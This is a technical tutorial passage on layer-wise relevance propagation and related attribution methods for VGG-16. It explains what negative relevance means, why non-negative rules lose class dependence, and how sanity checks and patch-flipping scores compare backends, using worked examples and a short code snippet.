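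Summing can also hide relevance. The bottom-left 2 by 2 block of the grid contains 2, 0, 0 and −2, which sum to zero, so pooling turns it white. This affects LRP-0 maps most because their sign alternates from pixel to pixel, and Gibaru and Nyiri found that the values largely cancel within patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Shrinking a finished picture for print has a similar effect. One remedy is to pool the positive and negative values separately and draw two maps with the same limit, but this preserves noise as well as real counter-evidence.

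### What blue means

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) describes pixels with negative relevance as evidence against the presence of the class. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes them more exactly, as pixels that contributed to reducing the chosen logit. Even this description holds only under the chosen rules. In the small network from the earlier sections, the second input was strongly blue with LRP-0 but had no relevance with z-plus.

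A blue region need not support another class, because plain LRP considers only the target class, as *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) points out. A feature that lowers all 1,000 logits by the same amount can be blue in every map, yet it leaves every probability unchanged. Similarly, a feature that adds 3 to the "castle" logit and 5 to the "church" logit is red in the castle map, although it makes "church" more likely relative to "castle".

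Comparing classes requires a different calculation. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) builds a virtual class from all the other classes and subtracts the virtual class's map from the target's. A negative difference means the pixel favours the virtual class, but the method sets negative differences to zero, so its finished maps contain no blue.

Removing a blue region need not raise the score either. Take two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden units:

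- The first hidden unit is 4 times the second input, which is 4.
- The second hidden unit is 6 times the second input minus 5 times the first, which is 1.

The logit, which is the first hidden unit minus the second, is 3. LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 5 and −2. Setting the blue second input to zero turns off both hidden units, and the logit falls from 3 to 0. The negative relevance correctly describes the effect of a small change: lowering the second input from 1 to 0.9 raises the logit to 3.2. But below 5/6 the second hidden unit is off, so reducing the input further lowers the logit.

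*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result on VGG-16. They set the pixels with the most negative relevance to zero, 100 at a time, up to 4,000. Accuracy fell quickly when they used the existing methods that produce negative relevance to choose the pixels.

Part of the fall may come from the damage to the image. In *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, Nam and Lee (2022) report that networks are more vulnerable to small scattered changes than to the loss of one compact area, and the blue pixels in many LRP maps are scattered.

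Negative evidence can pass such a test. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), which uses a different attribution method, found that removing negative evidence from ImageNet images raised the average probability of the top class. Anyone who wants to claim that a blue region held the score back should therefore remove the region and check whether the score rises.

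A lack of blue doesn't rule out inhibition, because a pixel's colour shows only its net relevance. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019), which studied brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, explains that inhibition can also lower the relevance of nearby positive areas. On a map, those areas would be a paler red.

### Where blue comes from

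Blue has three main sources in VGG-16:

- **Negative weights in the dense layers.** A feature can be active and count against the class. For example, a unit that responds to wheels may have a negative weight for "castle".
- **Inhibitory weights in the convolutions.** A pattern can suppress a unit that would have supported the class.
- **Near-cancelling sums.** As explained earlier, LRP-0 can pass down large red and blue values from a neuron that has almost no effect on the score.

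The rule for the layer where the blue arises determines what happens to it:

| Source | LRP-0 | LRP-epsilon | LRP-gamma | Alpha 2, beta 1 | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative dense weights | Keeps it | Keeps it, but fades weak neurons | Reduces it | Fixes its share | Removes it |
| Inhibitory convolution weights | Keeps them | Keeps them, but fades weak neurons | Reduces them | Fixes their share | Removes them |
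| Near-cancelling sums | Keeps them | Damps them | Limits them | Limits them | Removes them |

These entries assume a positive logit. Each applies to one layer at a time, so a composite can remove blue from one source and keep it from another.

The map at Conv4_3 can contain blue only from the dense layers and the three convolutions of block 5. A pixel map may add blue from ten more convolutions. If the pixel map is much bluer than the enlarged Conv4_3 map, the extra blue comes either from those lower layers or from values that had cancelled in the channel sum. Pooling the pixel map over patches about as wide as the regions of Conv4_3 units helps show whether the extra blue forms coherent areas or just fine speckle.

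Changing one rule at a time can narrow down the source of blue relevance. When z-plus replaces LRP-0 in block 5, any blue that disappears from Conv4_3 arose from inhibition or near-cancelling sums in that block, and any that remains comes from the dense layers. Repeating the calculation with a tiny amount of noise added to the image helps to identify near-cancelling sums, because relevance from them is likely to change more than the logit.

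LRP-0 produces a lot of noise of this kind, and about half the relevance in Gibaru and Nyiri's LRP-0 maps was negative. A larger gamma reduces the noise. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) split LRP maps for the class "paddle" into components and compared gammas of 0.04 and 0.11. At the higher value, fewer and less noisy components accounted for most of the map. The explanations also varied in fewer ways, so a large gamma may remove real differences along with the noise.

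### Relative Attributing Propagation

Nam and colleagues also use red and blue, but their blue means that a pixel had little influence. They object that LRP-alpha-beta gives strongly active units both large positive and large negative relevance. In their picture of a dog, the positive and negative maps covered the same parts of the animal. Combining the maps cancelled much of the relevance and left red and blue pixels side by side, which look purple from a distance.

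Their alternative, Relative Attributing Propagation or RAP, has three steps:

1. Divide the logit among the units of the last hidden layer according to their contributions. Then replace each share with its absolute value and rescale the results to the original total. A unit that strongly lowers the score now counts as much as one that strongly raises it.
2. In the layers below, divide each neuron's relevance among its exciting inputs, as z-plus does. Also give its inhibiting inputs an extra amount, equal to the neuron's relevance times the inhibiting share of all its contributions by size.
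3. Add up the extra amounts in the layer and subtract the total evenly from all active units. This restores conservation and pushes the least influential units below zero.

RAP repeats the last two steps down to the first layer, where it uses the z-B rule.

If the only neuron in a layer has a relevance of 1.5 and its inputs contribute 2, −1 and 0.1, LRP-0 gives those inputs about 2.73, −1.36 and 0.14. RAP first gives them 1.43, 0.48 and 0.07, then subtracts 0.16 from each, which leaves 1.27, 0.32 and −0.09. RAP therefore colours the inhibiting input red and the weakly exciting one blue, the reverse of LRP-0.

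On VGG-16, Nam and colleagues compared the colours inside and outside a box around the object. They added the average red outside the box to the average blue inside it, then divided by the sum of the average red inside and the average blue outside, so lower scores are better. RAP scored 0.25, compared with 0.62 for LRP-alpha-beta with alpha 2 and beta 1 and 0.99 for Gradient × Input. Removing the pixels that RAP coloured blue barely changed the network's accuracy.

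These results are consistent with a method that separates an object from its background, but they don't show that RAP finds counter-evidence. A map scores better on the box measure when the background is blue, regardless of how the background affected the logit. In the basketball photograph, the court raised the logit, so a map that correctly coloured it red would score worse. Removing pixels with little influence should leave accuracy almost unchanged, whereas removing true counter-evidence might raise it.

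RAP's first step also discards information about the class. Biases aside, two classes with exactly opposite output weights would get the same map with red and blue swapped. Nam and Lee later replaced this starting point with a signed map based on the gradient of the target class, partly because LRP-based methods tended to produce the same picture for different classes.

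## Checking that the map depends on the class

A simple test of a backend is to explain two classes on the same photograph and compare the maps. If the maps look alike even though the evidence for the two classes should lie in different places, they can't show why the network preferred one class to the other.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, which is well suited to this check because the two animals occupy different parts of the picture. Of the LRP maps described earlier, only those from composites separated the animals. In the same comparison, Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, also failed to separate them, as did PatternAttribution, which weights the backward pass by signal directions estimated from data.

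Most ImageNet photographs show only one class of object, so a map that outlines the main object usually looks right. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, suggest this as one reason few people had noticed the problem.

The maps need a common scale before they are compared. In another of Kohlbrenner and colleagues' examples, VGG-16 gives "Siamese cat" a logit of 19.28 and "Persian cat" 11.12. With a rule that conserves relevance, the Siamese map's total is about 1.7 times the Persian map's, even if both maps have the same pattern. Dividing each map by its total removes this difference.

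### How non-negative rules lose the class

A propagation rule multiplies the relevance of one layer by a matrix to get the relevance of the layer below. Each column lists the shares that one upper neuron passes down. Under z-plus, no share is negative and, ignoring biases, each column sums to one.

Take a layer with two units above and two below, and let the matrix be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

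Suppose that every layer has the same matrix, and that all the relevance starts on the first unit for class 1 and on the second unit for class 2.

| Layers crossed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Difference in the first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
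| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.008 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two maps by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Both maps approach (0.571, 0.429), and so do both columns of the product of the matrices. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, so it produces the same pattern from any incoming relevance, and only the total can vary. The class then affects the map only through the size and sign of its logit.

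In a real network, every layer has its own matrix, which also depends on the image. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices still approaches rank one as the number of matrices grows, provided the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. They argue geometrically that each new column of the product is a non-negative mixture of the old columns, so it lies inside the cone they span, and this cone narrows with every layer.

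The theorem concerns an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only sixteen layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore also simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the channel counts of VGG-16, treating each convolution as a 1 by 1 kernel. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within floating-point precision.

A relevance map loses its dependence on the class more slowly as it passes back through convolutional layers than through dense ones. A dense layer mixes relevance from the whole image, whereas a 3 by 3 convolution mixes it only among neighbouring positions. The relative strengths of distant regions can therefore still depend on the class after the pattern of channels within each region no longer does.

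Negative shares can prevent the loss. The matrix with columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also conserves relevance, but it multiplies the difference between the classes by 3 at each layer. After four layers the maps are (41, −40) and (−40, 41). They are almost exact opposites, but in each map one unit of relevance has grown into 81 units of red and blue, the same growth that makes LRP-0 maps noisy.

### Measurements on VGG-16

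Sixt and colleagues compared VGG-16's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class on 200 ImageNet validation images. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. Methods whose matrices approach rank one, including z-plus and deep Taylor, scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the difference between the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" was visible only when plotted on its own colour scale.

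To find where in the network the class stops affecting the map, they replaced the relevance at the top with two sets of random numbers and propagated each set downward. At each layer they measured the cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the convolutional layers they compared the channels at each position separately. The median similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference image. Z-plus was among the fastest to converge.

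The LRP-alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 also converged, although its maps contain blue, so blue in a map doesn't prove that the map depends on the class. With alpha 5 and beta 4, the rule converged less strongly on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.

DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues propagated the two separately, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their view that this interaction keeps the map dependent on the class.

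*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* had reported the same failure on VGG-16 a year earlier, using z-plus in the hidden layers and z-B at the pixels. Maps for the three most probable classes, and for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred, were almost identical. Gu, Yang and Tresp blamed the ReLUs and pooling layers, because the same units are active whichever class is explained, so relevance can reach only the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and they have the better case. Gradient × Input passes through the same active units and pooling winners but still gives different maps for different classes, because the amount and sign of relevance can vary even when the pixels it can reach are fixed.

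### Bringing the class back

A composite that uses LRP-0, a signed rule, in VGG-16's three dense layers preserves class information where z-plus would lose it fastest. In the resulting map, blue still marks evidence that lowers the chosen logit.

Sixt and colleagues found that this solves only part of the problem. In the composites they tested, with LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutions, convergence began as soon as the relevance reached the convolutions. The dense layers could still determine how strong each region was, but not which details appeared within it. In the "tiger cat" map, the red's location on the cat is therefore informative about the class, but the stripes inside the red area may depend more on what the early layers detect than on what separates a tiger cat from a dog.

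**Contrastive LRP.** Gu and colleagues construct the opposing map, which this method subtracts from the target's, in one of two ways:

- They divide the target's score equally among the other 999 classes and propagate it from there.
- They keep the target class but reverse the sign of its weights in the last layer.

Both maps start from the same total, so their difference sums to zero. The published method sets the negative values in this difference to zero. If one keeps them, red and blue always balance, so the amount of blue does not indicate how much counter-evidence the network found.

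Blue also means different things in the two versions. When the other classes are the opponent, a blue pixel has a larger share of their relevance than of the target's. With reversed weights, no other class is involved. For an output with contributions of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a logit of 1.5, the target map gives the units in the layer below (1.2, 0, 0.3), the reversed map gives (0, 1.5, 0), and the difference is (1.2, −1.5, 0.3). Blue starts at the unit that lowers the target's logit, but the subtraction determines its strength. If that unit's contribution were −0.01 and the logit were still 1.5, it would also get −1.5.

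In photographs of zebras and elephants, plain LRP marked both animals whichever class was being explained, while both contrastive versions marked only the animal of that class. Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting the maps does not stop them from converging. In the 2 by 2 example, the maps after four layers differ by only (0.008, −0.008), but a palette scaled to the maximum of that difference would draw it as full red and full blue. The difference does carry information about the classes, but the picture does not show how small it is compared with the original maps.

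**Softmax-Gradient LRP.** An equal penalty for all 999 other classes treats "church" and "goldfish" alike when the question is why the network chose "castle". In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida weight the penalty by probability instead. If $p_t$ is the probability of the target and $p_n$ that of another class, the starting relevance is

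$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\,p_n .$$

These values also sum to zero. Suppose "castle" has a probability of 0.59 and "church" 0.13, the upper limits worked out earlier for Montavon's photograph. "Castle" then starts with 0.242 and "church" with −0.077, which is 32% of the total penalty. Under Contrastive LRP, "church" would get 0.1% of the penalty, the same as every other class.

The formula is the gradient of the probability with respect to the logits, so the map fades when the network is nearly certain, as explained earlier. Here, however, the comparison between classes is intended, and rescaling the map restores its strength. The method uses z-plus below the output, then sets negative pixels to zero. Otherwise, blue would mark pixels that are evidence for other likely classes.

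| Method | What blue means if one keeps it | Total of the map |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in the dense layers | Lowers the target's logit | The logit, less bias shares |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | Favours the average other class | Zero |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | Feeds units with negative weights for the target | Zero |
| Softmax-Gradient LRP | Favours the likely rivals | Zero |

Tests that use only the main object's class can miss a lack of class dependence, because a method can do well on a photograph with one main object just by finding that object. Gu and colleagues covered a 9 by 9 patch around the most relevant pixel and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. On VGG-16, the drop was 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for its two contrastive versions. Guided Backpropagation had the largest drop, 0.448, although it hardly distinguishes between classes.

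Iwana and colleagues therefore repeated a similar test on VGG-16 for the class with the second-highest probability. Covering the patch identified by Softmax-Gradient LRP lowered that probability the most at every patch size. Covering the patch identified by plain LRP raised it, presumably because the patch lay on the main object. This test gives stronger evidence of class dependence than a picture of a zebra because it checks the map against the network's output.

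Softmax-Gradient LRP did badly when the object filled the whole image. It also did badly when the target was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce, because the penalties for other classes overwhelmed the target's relevance.

### Randomising the weights

A check related to the two-class test changes the network rather than the class being explained. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and looked at whether the maps changed. They randomised layers cumulatively from the output down until no trained layer was left, and also randomised single layers while the others kept their trained weights. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images.

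Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed under these tests. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, though Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had exaggerated this result for the early layers. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images similar to some of the maps.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the classifier Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible in the Gradient × Input map. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high, but the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Multiplying an image by random numbers leaves bright areas prominent, so the outline survives while the map's colours become arbitrary. Anyone comparing red and blue maps should therefore compare signed values.

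Sixt and colleagues ran the top-down check on VGG-16 for a wider set of methods. Maps from the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z-plus map, which is expected when the new logit is negative, so they also compared the inverted map and kept the higher similarity. Maps from the composites changed, but mostly in the strength of regions rather than the detail within them.

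*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists such failures as the typical weakness of backpropagation with modified rules. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, as showing the input information that a network uses rather than scoring the inputs. Under this interpretation, a stable map could be useful, but its red could no longer mean evidence for a particular class.

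#### The reply from LRP researchers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they object to ranking explanation methods by how much it changes. They give two main reasons.

One problem with comparing maps by SSIM is that it favors noisy methods. SSIM depends on how the two maps vary together within each patch, so two unrelated noisy maps score near zero. Because low similarity counts as a pass, a method that returned random numbers would do very well. Gradient × Input also benefits, because its values in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise.

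The other is that random upper layers still receive the trained lower layers' activations, and large activations are likely to keep making large contributions under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a group of inputs with weaker activations contributes more than a stronger group with the same number of inputs. If the activations differ by a factor of at least 10 and the stronger group's contribution is positive, that chance is about 3% or less. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized.

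One test on VGG-16 left the layers up to layer 12 unchanged and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The maps were made with a composite of LRP-gamma in the convolutions and LRP-0 in the dense layers. Hats, fingers and the outline of a fish stood out in red or blue both before and after randomisation, while a lake and a lawn stayed pale.

This explains why a good map may change only moderately, but it doesn't justify a map that barely changes. It also doesn't apply to the two-class test, in which every weight keeps its trained value, so Sixt and colleagues' near-identical maps for different classes remain a problem for z-plus.

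Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map. A pass shows only that they do. A failure rules out z-plus maps for explaining a choice between classes, though they may still show which features the lower layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this may be enough for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features are predictive and the data contain little conflicting evidence. The similarity measure also affects the result. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applied the check to a transformer, rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson correlation when the final classification layer was randomised.

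### Whether stopping at Conv4_3 helps

Relevance at Conv4_3 has passed through only six layers with weights, compared with sixteen at the pixels, but three of the six are dense layers, where non-negative rules lose class information fastest. In Sixt and colleagues' simulation, seven non-negative matrices were enough to remove every measurable difference. A deep Taylor map at Conv4_3 is therefore likely to be nearly as insensitive to the class as one at the pixels.

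The rules above the layer matter more than the number of layers:

- With LRP-0 in all six layers, as in the settings of Chormai and colleagues, no non-negative matrix has acted yet. The relevance is activation times gradient, and it differs between classes as far as the gradients do. The positive gammas below Conv4_3 favour positive contributions, so the pixel maps may separate the classes less well than the Conv4_3 tensors do.
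- With LRP-0 in the dense layers and z-plus in block 5, the relevance has crossed three non-negative convolutions. The 28 by 28 map can still show different regions for the two classes, but the mix of channels within a region may already be similar. This matters to anyone who wants to know which features support the class, not just where they are.
- With z-plus in all six layers, both the regions and the channels are suspect.

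Gu and colleagues' results show that the convolutional layers alone can remove most of the difference between maps. They explained eight units of VGG-16's first dense layer for a photograph of a toyshop, and plain LRP gave almost the same map for all eight. The contrastive version with reversed weights showed that some of these units responded to different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda.

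It is easy to run the two-class test at Conv4_3 directly. For LRP-0, let `relevance(t)` be a function that runs the earlier Conv4_3 code for class `t` and returns `R`:

```python
cat, dog = relevance(282), relevance(239)
place = F.cosine_similarity(cat.sum(1).flatten(),
                            dog.sum(1).flatten(), dim=0)
channels = F.cosine_similarity(cat, dog, dim=1)   # 1 x 28 x 28
```

Class 282 is "tiger cat" and class 239 is "Bernese mountain dog". `place` measures how similar the two 28 by 28 maps are, and `channels` measures how similar the mix of features is at each position. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the maps need no rescaling.

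You can test another backend by replacing `relevance` with its Conv4_3 output and comparing the results with those for LRP-0. If LRP-0 gives clearly different maps and the other backend gives similarities near 1, the other backend has probably removed the difference. Under z-plus, a value near −1 is just as bad, because the two maps have the same pattern and a negative logit has flipped the sign of one. If both backends give similar maps, the network may use the same evidence for both classes, such as walls and towers for "castle" and "church".

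Noise can also make maps differ, so a low similarity needs a control. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the image and explaining "tiger cat" again shows how much the map varies when the class stays the same. The difference between the cat and dog maps should be much larger than this variation, and it should remain after averaging both maps over small patches. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the LRP rules differ on VGG-16 in how much their maps depend on the class.

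## Measuring which backend gives the better map

Comparing the maps for two classes can rule out a backend but can't rank those that pass. Ranking is difficult because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, there is no true attribution to compare a map with. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, either by removing the regions a map marks as important and recording how the score changes, or by measuring how much of the relevance lies on the object. These tests also work for methods outside the LRP family, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling.

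### Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling

Integrated Gradients compares the photograph $x$ with a reference image $\tilde x$, often a uniform grey. It follows a path from the reference to the photograph, usually a straight line, and averages the gradient of the logit $f$ along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde x + t\,(x-\tilde x)\big)\,dt .$$

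The relevance adds up to $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$, so the biases receive no relevance of their own. In practice, a program averages the gradient over typically 10 to 100 steps, according to Chormai and colleagues. The choice of reference matters because a pixel with the same value as the reference gets no relevance, even if it lies in the middle of the object.

In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input up from zero doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. The gradient is therefore the same at every step, so Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives the same result as Gradient × Input. For the small network from the earlier sections, with inputs (2, 1, 1), both give (5, −4, 0).

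Adding a bias of −0.3 to the first hidden unit keeps that unit off for the first fifth of the path. Gradient × Input still gives (5, −4, 0), but Integrated Gradients gives (4.2, −3.6, −0.2), which adds up to the new logit of 0.4. The third input turns slightly blue because, during that first fifth, it affects the logit only through the hidden unit that lowers it.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among cooperating players. Here the players are parts of the image. One adds the parts to an empty image in some order and records how much each addition changes the score. A part's relevance is its average change over all possible orders.

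In the small network without biases, adding the three inputs in order, starting from a logit of 0, changes the logit by 4, −3 and 0. Averaging the changes over all six orders happens to give the same values. These are smaller in magnitude than under LRP-0 because the calculation includes cases in which a missing input leaves a ReLU off.

A VGG-16 input image has far too many pixels to try every order, so Shapley value sampling draws a few orders at random. Chormai and colleagues drew 25 orders, grouped the pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16, and replaced each missing patch with grey. One map takes about 25 × 196 = 4,900 forward passes. Using single pixels instead of patches would take about 1.25 million.

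| Backend | Work for one map of the image, with their settings |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| LRP | 1 forward and 1 modified backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 forward and 10 backward passes |
| Shapley value sampling | About 4,900 forward passes |

LRP's running time also depends on the rule. On an NVIDIA T1000 graphics card, Gibaru and Nyiri measured a median of 0.11 seconds per image for LRP-0, 0.16 for z-plus and 0.26 for their version of alpha 2, beta 1. Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which needs repeated passes through the network, took 22 seconds.

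Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also assign relevance to Conv4_3. For Integrated Gradients, Chormai and colleagues start the path from a layer of zeros and take 100 steps. For the Shapley value, they suggest treating each channel as one player, because 401,408 individual units would be too many. With 25 orderings of the channels, this still requires about 12,800 passes through the upper layers.

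The version of the Shapley value that treats each channel as one player divides the channel's relevance by its total activation and uses the result as the context entry at every position. Like Grad-CAM, it is therefore a poor guide to where the evidence in a channel lies.

### Turning a map into a score

Patch flipping tests whether the regions with the most relevance are the ones the score depends on:

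1. Divide the image into patches and add up the relevance in each.
2. Remove the patches one after another, starting with the most relevant.
3. Record the class score after each step.
4. Measure the area under the resulting curve.

This area is the AUPC, short for "area under the patch-flipping curve". If $x^{(\tau)}$ is the image after step $\tau$ and $w_\tau$ is the fraction of patches removed in that step, then

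$$\mathrm{AUPC} = \sum_\tau w_\tau\,\frac{f(x^{(\tau-1)}) + f(x^{(\tau)})}{2}.$$

A lower AUPC is better because it means the score fell early. The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) adds a second run that removes the least relevant patches first. It is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better and a random map scores about zero.

Suppose a blank image has a logit of 2, and four patches add 6, 3, 2 and −1 to it, for a total of 12. Map 1 ranks the patches correctly. Map 2 has no blue and makes the −1 patch slightly redder than the patch worth 2.

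| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, most relevant first | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Map 1, least relevant first | 12 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 9.75 |
| Map 2, most relevant first | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Map 2, least relevant first | 12 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 9 |

Map 1 has an AUPC of 4.25 and an ABPC of 5.5, compared with 5 and 4 for map 2. Map 1 scores better on both measures, but the difference in ABPC is larger because removing the blue patch first raises the logit to 13. The AUPC is a weak test of the blue patches because they are removed last, when little of the image is left.

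Papers run this test differently, so their scores are not on the same scale. Chormai and colleagues use an inpainting algorithm to fill each removed patch from its surroundings and count negative scores as zero, while Gibaru and Nyiri blur the patch. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) describes an older version that replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of the image, with random values.

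Localisation scores measure how much of the relevance lies on the object. Gibaru and Nyiri use the object's outline and count both red and blue by absolute value. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use the box around the object and count only red. They also report a weighted score, which multiplies the share of red inside the box by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains 60% of the red, the plain score is 0.6 and the weighted score is 2.4. A uniform map has a weighted score of 1.

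The two conventions differ in whether they count blue. If a map has 8 units of red and 2 of blue on the object, and 1 of each elsewhere, the object's absolute share is 10/12, or 0.83, and its share of red is 8/9, or 0.89. Extra blue on the object would raise the absolute share and leave the share of red unchanged.

### LRP rules compared on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri applied six rules to the torchvision VGG-16, using the logit of the predicted class. They measured the bias share, the negative relevance and the ABPC on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes. They measured localisation on 200 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset.

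The class correlation comes from another 50 Imagenette photographs. It compares how the maps for the two highest-scoring classes rank the pixels by absolute relevance, where 1 means the same ranking. The last column gives the median change in the map after adding the tiny noise described in the section on LRP rules. That noise changed the logit by only about 0.000005.

| Rule | Logit left to biases | Negative relevance | ABPC | Share on the animal | Class correlation | Change under noise |
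|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 | 1.5% |
| z-plus | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 | 0.06% |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 | 0.073% |
| Activity-weighted alpha-beta | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 | 0.11% |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 | – |
| Sinkhorn with inhibition | 40% | 2% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 | – |
| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – | – |

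The alpha 2, beta 1 row uses the repaired version of the rule described earlier. "Sinkhorn with inhibition", which adds negative contributions to the Sinkhorn method, took 93 seconds per image.

The LRP-0 pixel maps did badly, with an ABPC about an eighth of that of z-plus. Their red and blue pixels also nearly cancelled, leaving 92% of the logit to the biases. For a logit of 12, the pixels would sum to about 1, so the sum over a region would be a poor measure of the region's share of the logit.

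Z-plus and alpha 2, beta 1 tied on the ABPC, with an average difference on the same photographs of 0.000 and an uncertainty of 0.003. Patch flipping therefore gives no reason to prefer either method, even though the z-plus map has no blue and the alpha 2, beta 1 map is a fifth blue. Alpha 2, beta 1 put slightly more relevance on the animal, but some of this may be blue, because the localisation score counts both colours.

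The class correlation is evidence against both. Every rule except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost identically for the top two classes. LRP-0's maps differed more between the classes, though some of that difference may be noise. The correlation uses absolute values, so it doesn't measure changes in a pixel's colour between the two classes.

Gibaru and Nyiri did not test LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma or a composite, so their results don't cover the settings that the earlier sections recommended for red and blue maps. The LRP-0 row is not a good reason to decide against using LRP-0 only above Conv4_3.

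The ranking also changes with the network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, activity-weighted alpha-beta had the best ABPC, at 0.249, while LRP-0 and a repaired z-plus both scored 0.216. Gradient × Input, which differs from LRP-0 on that network, scored 0.063.

In a further experiment on VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri chose 200 photographs in which the network predicted a cat or dog and the head was visible, and divided each into head, body and background. In the median photograph, the head took up 21% of the image but received 51% of the pixel relevance under z-plus. Per unit area, the head received 2.5 times as much relevance as the body.

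They also traced the head's relevance back through individual channels. At Conv4_3, half of it passed through 65 of the 512 channels, compared with 24 at Conv5_3. With activity-weighted alpha-beta, the count at Conv4_3 rose to 87, so the number of channels that seem to matter depends on the backend. They add that these shares describe the flow of relevance under a given rule and do not test the channels' causal role.

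### LRP compared with its rivals

The comparison by Chormai and colleagues is a few years older, but it covers a composite and both competing methods. They used five validation images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but tested Shapley value sampling on only a tenth of those images because it requires so much computation. The table gives the AUPC for two trained versions of VGG-16 and for the newer NFNet-F0.

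| Backend | VGG-16, torchvision | VGG-16, NetDissect | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.32 | 7.85 | 5.42 |
| Gradient × Input | 7.08 | 6.24 | 5.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.18 | 6.23 | 4.88 |
| LRP | 5.78 | 4.91 | 3.64 |
| Shapley value sampling | 4.91 | 4.64 | 3.77 |

The error bars are at most 0.13 for Shapley value sampling and 0.06 for the other methods. Shapley value sampling was clearly ahead of LRP on the torchvision model. The gap was small on the other two networks, and the two methods tied at 4.98 on the NetDissect model for a separate set of 50 classes. LRP came close to Shapley value sampling, or beat it, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

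Integrated Gradients improved on Gradient × Input by 0.90 on one VGG-16 and by only 0.01 on the other. The two models have the same architecture but different weights, so a result for one VGG-16 may not hold for another.

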